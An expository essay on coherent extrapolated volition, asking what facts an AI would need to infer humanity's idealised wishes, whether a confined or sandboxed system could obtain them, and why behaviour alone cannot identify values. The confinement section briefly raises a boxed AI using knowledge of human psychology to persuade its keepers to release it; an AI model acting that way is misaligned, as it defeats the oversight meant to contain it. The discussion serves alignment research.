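# What an AI would need to know to infer humanity's extrapolated volition, and whether a confined system could learn it

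## What extrapolated volition and confinement mean

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposed goal for an AI far more capable than any human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI would work out what human beings would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer, and act where they would then agree, rather than take orders or follow a moral code written by its programmers. To do this, it would need information about human beings. Others who worry about very capable AI have suggested keeping it sealed off from the world, at least at first. A sealed system may receive very little information of any kind, so the two proposals may be incompatible, depending on the details of each.

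### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky explains volition with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, yet in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this sense his volition. A person's volition is what they would choose without the mistakes of fact and reasoning that can affect their actual decisions.

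Someone who gives Fred box A does what he asked but doesn't help him, and there are several ways to explain why. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the diamond, and box A was only his guess about where it was. Had he known the facts, he would have asked for box B. These explanations agree in this case but can conflict in harder ones. For example, a person might be happy with an outcome that they would have refused if they had been better informed.

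In a harder case, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and the question is what code a safe AI should run. Before he could answer, he would need years of education and would have to settle moral questions he cannot yet pose. Depending on how that education went, he would probably write a different AI. Yet some of his present wishes already bear on the question. Fred does not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that turned the solar system into paperclips.

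Nobody can read a person's volition directly, so some rule has to turn knowledge about Fred into a statement of what Fred would want. Yudkowsky calls this rule a "dynamic"; a plainer name is the extrapolation procedure. It takes in knowledge about Fred (perhaps a complete readout of his brain, or a rougher model of his mind) and knowledge about the world, such as which box holds the diamond. He describes the step between input and answer only as "something complicated". He also warns that calling a procedure extrapolation doesn't guarantee that its answer makes sense. A programmer could write one that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and interprets the waving of its leaves. So a system might know everything about Fred and the boxes and still produce nonsense because its extrapolation procedure is bad.

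### The definition, clause by clause

The full definition covers humankind. CEV is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and six further clauses follow.

The diamond example illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster also covers thinking better. Yudkowsky imagines someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for getting a banana, who after another week's thought would find a simple way and prefer it. Being more the people we wish we were brings in wishes about one's own wishes. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and explains that Steve is a danger to others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. The example depends on looking inside Fred's head, which Yudkowsky admits humans can't do, and Fred's own account of his motives is misleading.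 Having grown up farther together accounts for social influence. People form their views around others, so the procedure has to estimate how they would change one another over years of contact and argument, and must not extrapolate each person in isolation.

Two clauses limit where the AI acts. First, the extrapolation has to converge. Where humankind's future views diverge because people have yet to make some large decision, the AI should keep the options open and wait. Second, different people's wishes have to cohere, which depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them. A weak, confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement by Yudkowsky, gives an example in which nearly everyone, after extrapolation, might want not to be turned into paperclips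 but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not intervene over toppings.

The last two clauses apply the definition to itself. People get a say in which of their desires count, so Fred could have his hatred left out. They also get a say in the procedure, which rewrites itself or gives way to something else if they would prefer a different one or none.

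The programmers still have to write the first version, which Yudkowsky calls the initial dynamic, because he sees no way to start from nothing. It need not be the best possible procedure, but it has to work well enough to answer the question "what procedure would people want?" This is also why he extrapolates humankind together at the outset instead of giving each person a separate result. He argues that humankind together could later choose separate results, but that starting with separate results would leave no way to redesign the rules that govern how they interact.

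In the restatement, a wiki page last revised in 2023, Yudkowsky is more cautious about when to use CEV. He reserves it for developers who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated goals, and says it is not meant for the first AI anyone builds. He also reduces the extrapolation of a single person to three changes: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, with some added self-control.

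Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* distinguishes CEV from a related theory in ethics, which holds that asking what is right is the same as asking what one's extrapolated self would want. A reader can reject that theory and still ask what an AI would need to know to compute CEV.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Extrapolation can go badly even when the procedure is sound. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures of how badly, which he calls ad hoc and expects to replace.

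- Spread is how far the possible results for one person differ from one another. Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can say which way it will go.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Fred will refuse a banana if he gets one and complain if he doesn't.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would agree about box B in a second; other wishes he would accept only after long education, and some he would find incomprehensible.

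Spread matters most where information is the issue, because more data removes only one of its causes. Yudkowsky names quantum randomness, facts that are settled but unknown, and calculations too large for anyone to carry out. Learning more about Fred reduces the spread that comes from unknown facts, but not the spread that comes from quantum randomness or intractable calculations. A system that knew everything about Fred might therefore correctly conclude that his volition has no single answer to some question.

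When spread and muddle grow too large, Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess. He also suggests a shaky extrapolation should count for more as a veto than as an instruction. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. That is a fair reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake. A few pages later, he has second thoughts about building such rules into the initial dynamic. If similar rules survived, a poorly informed system could still do part of the job, because it might be able to object to a plan even if it knew too little to propose one.

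### Why the programmers supply a procedure

CEV is a form of indirect normativity. Pablo's *Indirect normativity*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines this as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. The alternative is to write the values down. The main reason for the indirect approach, which Nick Bostrom gives in *Superintelligence* (2014), is that people may not know what they want, what is good for them or what is right, and any guess from present understanding is probably deeply flawed. He concludes that it makes sense to hand part of the thinking to a system that is better at it.

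Yudkowsky also objects that lists leave things out. Human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and an AI with ten well-chosen principles would disregard every drive they didn't cover. It might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. A list also makes its writers' mistakes permanent. In the restatement, Yudkowsky gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have programmed in glorious death in battle.

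He draws an analogy there to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. One says it is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, the other 9.1 × 10⁻³⁴. Neither will accept an AI with the other's figure built in, and a compromise at 9.1 × 10⁻³¹ would satisfy neither. But they could agree to build an AI that reasons well from evidence and let it find the figure. Similarly, people who disagree about morals could agree on a procedure before anyone has seen its output.

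The comparison also shows a drawback of specifying a method for finding a figure instead of typing the figure in, which is that the method needs measurements. Similarly, if the content of CEV is to come from people, the AI needs some way to get it from them.

The procedure leaves the content to people only in part. Yudkowsky grants that the programmers' choice of starting point may have a huge effect, and that different starting points might settle into different final procedures. According to the restatement, even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" look value-laden. Somebody has to decide what counts as an error in Fred's thinking and what counts as part of who he is. The same difficulty arises in formal work that models people with a reward function (a score for outcomes) and a planner (the process, rational or not, that acts on the score).

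### Evidence, priors and bits

We can use the test in the essay *What is Evidence?* to judge whether information about people could reach an AI. An event is evidence about something only if it would have happened differently had that thing been different. A machine that beeps at winning lottery numbers doesn't help identify them if it beeps at every losing number too.

Some evidence is stronger than other evidence, and the strength can be put in numbers. In *The Bottom Line*, another essay on reasoning, there are again two sealed boxes and one diamond, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty ones to carry a blue stamp. Suppose the stamp is on 80% of full boxes and 20% of empty ones, and an AI that can see only box B finds a stamp there. Before it looked, it thought the two boxes equally likely. That starting judgement is its prior. Bayes' rule says how to revise it:

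odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if B is full ÷ chance of the evidence if B is empty)

The odds for box B started at 1 to 1 and the likelihood ratio is 80 to 20, so the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If the AI had started at 9 to 1 against box B, the same stamp would raise the odds for box B only to 4 to 9, about 31%, and the AI would hand Fred the other box.

Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule turns multiplication into addition, and base-2 logarithms give the evidence in bits (Yudkowsky 2016, *Bayes' rule*). One bit halves the possibilities. If the diamond were in one of eight boxes, a truthful answer to "is it in the first four?" would leave four. A less reliable test halves the wrong possibilities only on average. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky 2007) gives the example of a lottery with 131,115,985 combinations and a device that always beeps for the winner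 and beeps for a loser one time in four. A beep from one device provides two bits of evidence, but the device would still beep for nearly 33 million losing tickets. If a ticket passes the tests of fourteen independent devices, which together provide 28 bits, the odds that it is the winner are about 2 to 1. Singling out one possibility takes more evidence when there are more of them, and there are surely more than 131 million possible descriptions of what a human being values, although nobody has counted them.

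If full and empty boxes carry the stamp equally often, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so even a thousand stamps provide no evidence about whether a box is full. Fred's request can be just as uninformative. He may want the diamond, or he may just like box A. Since he believes the diamond is in A, he will ask for A either way, so his request doesn't show which he wants, even though the answer determines which box to give him. Asking again would get the same reply, but opening both boxes in front of him and watching what he reaches for would settle it.

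### Two kinds of confinement

In 2009 the philosopher David Chalmers gave a talk on how to contain a very capable AI. According to the blog post *the leakproof singularity* (2009), he proposed going slowly and creating the AI inside a simulated world with no way out and no external input. People would watch the simulation, but the AI must not be able to tell how they reacted, in case it used their reactions to persuade them to release it.

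That plan combines output confinement, which restricts what a system can send out or do, with input confinement, which restricts what information can reach it. A system can have one without the other. One that holds every book ever printed but cannot reply is confined only in its output, while one that runs a factory's machines but receives only temperature readings is confined mainly in its input. But the two limits are not independent. A question to Fred is an output, so a system that may send nothing also loses every input that would have come as an answer. A ban on seeing how people react also blocks the observation that would have shown whether Fred wanted the diamond or the box. Extrapolation requires knowledge of human psychology, which would also help an AI manipulate its keepers.

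The strictest input confinement is a formal sandbox, a closed environment of mathematics or simulation that deliberately gives the system no data about the real world, though its builders may leave traces of themselves in it. Looser arrangements might allow a fixed library, a limited number of questions, or measurements of brains. In all of these, someone chooses what the system receives, and that choice affects how useful the material is as evidence. The auction in *The Bottom Line* also features a clever arguer, who sells his services to the owner of box B. He writes down that B holds the diamond and then lists only the signs in its favour, so his paper is evidence about who paid him. A system whose keepers select its reading has a similar problem, unless it knows how they made the selection.

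A confined system could thus fail to find Fred's volition because it lacks facts about Fred or the boxes, or because it uses the wrong rule to combine them. More data might not correct a wrong rule. Which inputs does extrapolation need, and which of them could a confined system get?

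## The facts that extrapolation needs as input

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for CEV requires six kinds of input, though he never lists them together. Each is partly a matter of fact, which a system could in principle find out, and partly a matter of choice, which the programmers have to settle in the initial dynamic before the system has learned anything. Yudkowsky doesn't sort the inputs this way himself, and some of the boundaries are debatable.

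| Input | What the system has to find out | What the programmers have to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Individual minds | What each person believes, feels and wants, and why | What counts as a mistake |
| The world | Whatever people lack and would need to know, such as which box holds the diamond | How to reason from evidence, including a prior |
| Wishes about oneself | What sort of person each human being hopes to be | When such a wish overrides a present desire |
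| Influence between people | How people would change one another's minds over the years | Which influences to leave out |
| Who counts | Who exists, and what they are like | Whose volitions to extrapolate |
| Combination | How strongly and clearly each person holds each wish | How to weigh the wishes against one another |

People's wishes about themselves can settle many other questions. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person. Conversely, if someone hasn't yet decided what sort of person to be, hundreds or millions of their later decisions may be uncertain too.

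Yudkowsky concedes that social interaction is probably too complicated to predict exactly, but thinks the same is true of a single mind. People might also want the extrapolation to leave out some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

### Why the programmers have to choose anything

To fill in the right-hand column as well, the system would have to find out how people would like it to extrapolate them. Finding this out already takes an extrapolation procedure, so Yudkowsky sees no way to start without one.

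He illustrates this with a made-up word, "flongy". You would need a definition of it before you could ask what definition you would choose if you were flongier, but you can ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster without defining wisdom first. The system can then ask the wiser person who results, and so on, as long as it keeps track of how far each new version has moved from the original person.

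So the system starts from the programmers' choices but need not end with them. This is reassuring only to the extent that the first procedure is good enough to expose its own faults. If a procedure treated every moral scruple as a mistake, the system would extrapolate people without scruples and then consult those people about how to improve the procedure.

Facts about values come only from people. A correspondent worried that CEV might let a majority override rights that nobody should be able to override. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to ask the people who perceive such rights, because it could not find them recorded anywhere else.

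### What the verdict on Fred depends on

Fred's decision to kill Steve, whom he hates but calls a danger to others, shows how much information a single verdict can take. To leave the killing out of Fred's volition, Yudkowsky relies on five facts:

1. Fred believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
2. He hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
3. This hope would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred found out that celestial beings of pure energy are a myth.
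4. The history of Fred's mind shows that he wants to kill Steve because he hates him. His talk of protecting others is rationalisation.
5. If Fred hated less, he would repudiate the wish and be horrified at his earlier self.

Fred could report his moral belief and his hope in an interview, but the system would have to infer his real motive from his past mental states. Predicting what a disillusioned Fred or a less hateful Fred would think is harder still. Those changes have not happened, so no recording of the actual Fred shows their effects, and the system needs a model of him accurate enough to predict them.

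Changing one of these facts can change the verdict. If Fred's hope to stop hating had depended on the myth, it would have disappeared with the myth, and extrapolation would no longer have had that hope as a reason to reduce his hatred. If Fred would still want Steve dead after the hatred had gone, for the reason he gives, his extrapolated volition might still include killing Steve. It would then matter whether Steve really does hurt people, a fact about the world that Yudkowsky leaves aside.

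But none of the five facts implies that the procedure should reduce Fred's hatred and keep his scruples. If it removed his scruples instead, Fred would kill Steve and feel fine about it. Letting Fred say which of his desires count doesn't fully settle the matter, because he has both the hatred and the principles, and somebody has to decide that his answer should come from the principles. In the restatement, Yudkowsky acknowledges that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control which other parts.

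A list of Fred's choices would contain almost none of this. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) criticizes the economic concept of preference more generally, because it treats a person as a black box that takes in a situation and puts out a choice. In one psychological test, children get the treats on whichever tray they don't point at. Three-year-olds understand the rule, yet they frequently point at the tray with five treats and end up with two. Judged only by their choices, they would seem to prefer fewer treats.

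A black box also leaves out people's reasons, which a system needs in order to apply old values to new circumstances. American law used to hold that a landowner controlled everything above the land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress made the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the decision. As Sotala reads the case, the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little and it made air travel possible. A system given only the fact that people believed in unlimited ownership, without their reasons, could not have made that judgement.

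### How much detail is enough

The first question on Yudkowsky's list of previously asked questions is how anyone would extrapolate what people would think. He has in mind a model of each individual mind, detailed enough to approximate what would happen if someone inserted new knowledge into your head, had you sit and think for a year, or watched your opinions over fifty years of growing up. He then allows that most of the fine detail may be unnecessary, because it may only add to the spread or concern wishes that never cohere with anyone else's.

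The system has to predict the volition of a population, which can be easier than predicting that of one person. In Yudkowsky's example, an approximate extrapolation gives 99% confidence that a perfect one would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on some proposition. He thinks this might be good enough to write the next version of the procedure.

This could involve only a few thousand people. If a system could extrapolate individuals without error, it would need a random sample of about 2,650 people to estimate an 80% majority to within two percentage points with 99% confidence, whether humanity numbered a million or eight billion. The hard part is extrapolating individuals accurately. Errors cancel out if as many people are wrongly counted as agreeing as are wrongly counted as disagreeing, but a larger sample doesn't help if the model is wrong about everybody in the same way.

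Yudkowsky goes further and says that "extremely gross modeling from a tiny information base" might be enough to predict some aspects of CEV correctly. This is encouraging for a confined system, but he offers it as a "who knows", and he is thinking of a limited set of emergency measures that nearly everybody would want. He also admits that the spread could turn out so large that it would make no sense to speak of what humanity wanted, even in an emergency. (Whether people's views would in fact converge after reflection is an empirical question with its own evidence.)

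How accurate each model has to be depends partly on values. Arbital's *Faithful simulation* discusses this for a related task, running a scanned human brain on a computer. The brain is almost certainly chaotic, so no simulation will exactly reproduce the original's behavior, and someone has to decide which differences are acceptable. A slight but systematic error in simulating serotonin might turn the person into a psychopath. But a brain can also be described as computing whether its total number of synapse activations is odd or even, and nobody would mind if a simulation got that wrong.

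### When a model might be a person

Detail also raises an ethical problem. A detailed enough model of Fred may be conscious, and a system that runs it, gets its answer and switches it off may have created and killed someone. Checking the models could be worse than using them. Arbital describes an AI that tests its simulations by watching millions of simulated brains for ten seconds each, which could amount to creating and killing millions of people.

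The suggested alternative is to test smaller parts, from single neurons up to perhaps two interacting cortical columns, and to infer that the whole brain will behave properly. But errors too small to notice in any one part can all be in the same direction. One commenter on the page imagines a simulation that passes every test on its columns and still has an 80% chance of schizophrenia.

Yudkowsky points out that people constantly imagine and predict one another without creating new people. He accepts that a ban on sentient models may limit how well a system can predict individuals, but hopes the system could still make predictions about whole populations. He worries more that the ban might introduce systematic biases or stop the extrapolation from getting started. It might even prevent the system from working out what people would decide about which simulations count as sentient, and the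 system needs some answer to that to obey the ban. In 2004 he wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." Even a system with a perfect scan of every brain would face this difficulty, because it doesn't come from a shortage of data.

### How much people inherit

The amount of information in a human mind has no obvious limit, but the genome limits the part that is inherited. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and takes two bits to specify, which makes about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. In a discussion of *The heritability of human values*, an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, one participant argued from the size of the genome that people must learn most of what is in their brains. Another objected that a short program can produce a much larger output. That is true, but the program is itself a short description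 of the output, so 6 billion bits still limits how much information people get from their genes, though not the size of what the genes help to build.

What people learn is potentially much larger. In the same discussion, Jacob Cannell put the capacity of the adult brain's synapses at around 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times the ceiling for the genome. That figure measures capacity rather than what is actually stored, and much of what is stored has no bearing on values. Steven Byrnes estimated the relevant part more roughly, guessing that it would take thousands of lines of code to describe the brain's inborn reward system, but millions or billions to describe everything an adult likes. Byrnes, for example, likes a brand of chocolate, the Charles River and his neighbour Dani. He presumably has genes that affect his sense of taste and of beauty, but no gene for liking the Charles River, which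 he would like a bit more if he had had his first kiss there.

Whether genes can specify values at all is disputed. Alex Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, claims that they mostly can't do so directly. He reasons that people learn the concept of death, and it probably ends up in different neurons in different people, so genes have no fixed place to connect a circuit that would respond to thoughts about death with fear. Programmers would face a similar problem if they wanted an AI to value trees but had to write the code before training, without knowing where in the network its concept of a tree would form. Genes can connect circuits to the senses, whose wiring is predictable, so a built-in detector for cute faces is possible. Turner infers that people's values develop through learning from fairly simple inborn circuitry. He at one point put the probability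 that genes have access to several interesting kinds of thought at 8%, and later lowered it to 3%.

Miller replies in *The heritability of human values* (2022) that genes never need to find anything in a finished brain, because variants that happen to build a better brain spread. Genes also build spines, he argues, without access to a finished one. He cites an analysis of twin studies covering 17,804 traits, in which the average heritability was 0.49, and says that political, religious and moral values are moderately heritable too.

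These figures don't refute Turner. Heritability measures how much of the difference between people goes with genetic differences, and Miller himself says that the field studies variation, not the mechanism behind it. Someone could inherit a taste for order and learn from experience which politics satisfies it. Quintin Pope, who worked with Turner on the theory that Miller was criticising, said that the theory doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. A better objection appears in a comment on *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from parts of the brain that evolved before it, so genes might have indirect access to some learned concepts. Turner asked how anyone knew this.

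The inventory changes little whichever side is right. Even if the genome plainly encoded every inherited value, a system would need at most 6 billion bits to get them all, and it would still lack whatever people learn from their culture. The genome might not be enough even for the inherited values, because, as Miller observes, genes leave out whatever a child can be counted on to encounter in the world, such as objects that obey gravity. A sealed system given only a genome would lack those regularities.

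### Whose volitions, and by what rule

CEV starts from all human beings now alive, including uncontacted tribes and infants. For infants, even a complete model of the mind would be too little. A six-month-old's mind doesn't contain the idea that it is supposed to grow into an adult, which comes from its genes and its parents. Yudkowsky fears that a system that extrapolated infants from their minds alone might turn them into some sort of super-infant. This is one of his reasons for making the decision depend on humanity as a whole.

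It leaves out animals, the dead and any aliens. In the restatement, Yudkowsky argues that if people's extrapolated volitions favor giving animals a say, animals can be added later, whereas programmers who include them at the outset might be making a permanent mistake. He adds that extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, and that "the people who are still alive" is a simple group for everyone involved in the politics to agree on. One reader disputed in a comment that this group would be easy to agree on, and listed alternatives that others would press for, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. These alternatives would require quite different data. To include the dead, for example, a system would have to reconstruct their minds from whatever they left behind.

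The argument for including animals from the start is that humans may not care about them enough, even after extrapolation. Factory farming is one reason for this doubt. Similarly, few people would accept extrapolating only men on the assurance that extrapolated men would look after women. Yudkowsky's reply that humans can add animals later doesn't fully answer this argument, because it assumes humans would want to. If the programmers accepted the argument, the system would need models of minds that can't describe themselves in words, and the programmers would have to decide how likely a creature must be to have feelings before including it.

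In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares still recommend extrapolating the volition of all living humans. They defend this as the obvious default for people who disagree, not as an ideal. Other beings get some influence through the humans who care about them, or who would if they knew more. So even the humans-only version requires facts about animals, since what people would want for hens depends on what hens can feel. Where people's moral disagreements are fundamental, Yudkowsky and Soares would have the AI look for shared principles about how to handle such disagreements. A system would therefore have to learn how people think disputes should be settled, as well as which side they are on.

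The rule for combining volitions can matter as much as any fact about the people. Nick Bostrom proposed a model for weighing rival moral theories in which delegates bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then cancels out the value of heaven. The 1% could demand that all resources go to their own purposes in exchange for doing no harm, and the others would have no reason to refuse. Thomas Cederborg pointed this out, and in 2023 Yudkowsky agreed that it was more than enough reason not to start from that rule. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

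### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered adding a Last Judge in case the procedure works as designed but produces something terrible, though he wasn't sure one would be necessary. The judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. In the restatement, Yudkowsky suggested putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

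The judge is limited to one bit because a judge who could send back corrections would impose their own values on the result. Programmers who kept changing the procedure until they liked the result would do the same. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers perhaps three tries. He measures the influence over the future this gives them as about 1.6 bits, the information needed to choose one option out of three.

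The judge's bit may also be poor evidence. An American from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would have been appalled, and Yudkowsky thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today. Suppose a judge would reject 90% of bad futures but also 50% of good ones. A rejection would multiply the odds that the future is bad by only 1.8, while an approval would multiply the odds that it is good by 5.

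To consult the judge, the system has to describe the future to a human being, so its output can't be completely confined. If the judge answers 0, that bit doesn't show whether the system misunderstood Fred, put the diamond in the wrong box, or got everything right and shocked the judge.

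## Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

Fred's request for box A didn't show whether he wanted the diamond or the box. One remedy is to watch him in many more situations and look for the wish that best explains everything he does. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, studies this method. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers write a reward function, and a system searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. The inverse problem is to work out the reward function from the behaviour.

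Whether a system must find a person's true reward function depends on how the result will be used. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast imitating people with understanding them. A system that only has to copy a skilled driver can use any reward function that reproduces the driving, even if the driver cares about something else entirely, but it needs the true one to find out what the driver values. Extrapolation also needs the true one, because it applies people's values to circumstances in which they have never acted.

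The oldest difficulty is that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour. If all of Fred's options are equally good, whatever he does is optimal, and the system has accounted for his behaviour perfectly without learning anything about him. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the general problem to Stuart Russell in 1998. Two years later, Russell and Andrew Ng described the class of reward functions that fit a given behaviour and suggested choosing the one under which that behaviour is better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes a reward of zero for everything, but it assumes that Fred's choices are much better for him than the alternatives, which his behaviour doesn't show.

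### Planners and rewards

The early work also assumed that people act optimally. Fred didn't, because he asked for the wrong box. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a system could infer about someone without knowing how rational they were.

In their model, the planner that acts on a person's reward function includes all of the person's intelligence, ignorance and bias. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π the policy (the full rule for what the person does in every situation), then

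p(R) = π

The system's task is to infer the person's reward function, R, but it can observe at most their policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that it observes π perfectly. Since π specifies what the person would do in every situation, further observation would add nothing. They call a planner and a reward function compatible with a policy if the planner, given that reward function, produces that policy.

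Every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. To prove this, take any policy and define a planner that produces that policy whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof is trivial, as they say, but it means that behaviour puts no limit on the reward function until someone assumes something about the planner. They see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises. Fred, for example, might want the diamond, or he might want a solar system full of paperclips and be very bad at getting it.

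A theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues shows that a cautious system can't have much success looking for a course of action that does tolerably well under every reward function. The regret of a course of action is the best total reward available minus the total it achieves. Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible. This is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, so it doesn't predict that a system would serve real people this badly. But the system needs some assumption to rule out the absurd ones.

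### Why the simplest explanation is no better

Scientists have a similar problem, because infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. They usually prefer a simple curve. A system could similarly prefer the simplest compatible pair of planner and reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this pair probably wouldn't be the reasonable one, meaning the one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong.

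They measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it, which is called Kolmogorov complexity. They define three degenerate pairs that fit any policy. The planner −p treats every reward function as its negative, so (−p)(R) = p(−R).

| Pair | Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for Fred |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Indifferent: produces π from any reward function | 0 for everything | He doesn't care what happens |
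| (p_g, R_π) | Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He never makes a mistake, so he should get box A |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He always does what he least wants to do |

All three pairs are compatible with π. The indifferent planner produces π from any reward function, including zero. R_π is highest for the action that π picks, so the greedy planner picks that action too. In the last pair the two minus signs cancel, so −p_g(−R_π) = p_g(R_π) = π.

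The proof that they are also simple has five steps.

1. Take the simplest pair compatible with π, whatever it is, and let K be the length of the shortest program that outputs it.
2. Apply its planner to its reward function. Since the pair is compatible, the result is π. This adds one short instruction to the program.
3. Build a degenerate pair from π. For the indifferent pair, the program needs a planner that ignores its input and returns π, with a zero attached. For the greedy pair, it needs a reward function that checks whether an action is the one π picks, plus the instruction to take the highest-scoring action. For the anti-greedy pair, it also has to reverse both signs.
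4. These additions take some small number of bits, c, however complicated Fred is. So each degenerate pair has a complexity of at most K + c.
5. No compatible pair has a complexity below K. So all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest.

The proof holds only for programming languages in which the additions are short. One could invent a language in which the reasonable pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes pages, and the reasonable pair would then be the simplest. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but in ordinary ones "take the highest-scoring action" is a short loop.

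Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair isn't as simple, but they can't prove it, because a proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", which would come close to solving the whole problem. They argue that the reasonable pair has to contain a great deal of information that the policy doesn't. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. Most people would call this an error, but a reasonable pair has to include the size of the error for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as an error. In the 1970s, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which common answers violate standard decision theory. Their subjects disagreed about which answers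 were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So a decomposition of Fred's behaviour would partly depend on who made it and when.

The simplicity prior would then strongly disfavour the reasonable pair, because each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. If the reasonable pair were 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, the initial odds against it would be about 10³⁰ to 1. Observing more behaviour would not change those odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

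Another of Armstrong and Mindermann's results doesn't depend on the conjecture, so it would hold even if someone found a short theory of human rationality. If (p, R) is compatible with a policy, then so is (−p, −R), and the two have nearly the same complexity, since reversing two signs takes very little code. So even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, another pair would be almost as simple, and under it people want the exact opposite of what they seem to want and systematically fail to get it.

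Other measures of simplicity don't help much. The indifferent pair is still simple if we count a program's running time as well as its length, because its planner never uses the reward function. Limiting the reward function's complexity alone favours a reward of zero, and limiting the planner's complexity alone favours the greedy planner. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. That excludes all three degenerate pairs, but one could still meet the requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

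Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more lifelike example. Alice is playing poker with Bob and holds a full house. Only one of the 990 hands Bob could hold beats hers, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that she is likely to win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning hand, and be calling to flatter him with a big win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both explain the call. An observer who could see Alice's reasoning in her brain could tell which was right, but only if they already knew which parts of her brain represented cards and which represented Bob.

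### Picking A nine times out of ten

The most common planner in machine learning, called the softmax rule or Boltzmann rationality, allows for random mistakes. It makes the probability of each choice proportional to the exponential of β times the choice's expected utility, where β is a rationality parameter (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*). At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best option.

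Suppose that someone picks A over B 90% of the time. For two options, the rule gives

P(A) ÷ P(B) = exp(β × (R_A − R_B))

The left-hand side is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. Taking logarithms,

β × (R_A − R_B) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The data determine only this product. With β = 1 and a difference of 2.2, the person is fairly reliable and moderately prefers A. With β = 0.1 and a difference of 22, they make errors much more easily but care ten times as much. With β = −1 and a difference of −2.2, they prefer B and tend to pick the worse option. Researchers normally exclude this last case by requiring β to be at least zero, which is a sensible assumption but not one they learned from the choices.

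All three pairs assign the same probability to any record of choices between A and B, so even a million choices would provide no evidence about which pair is right.

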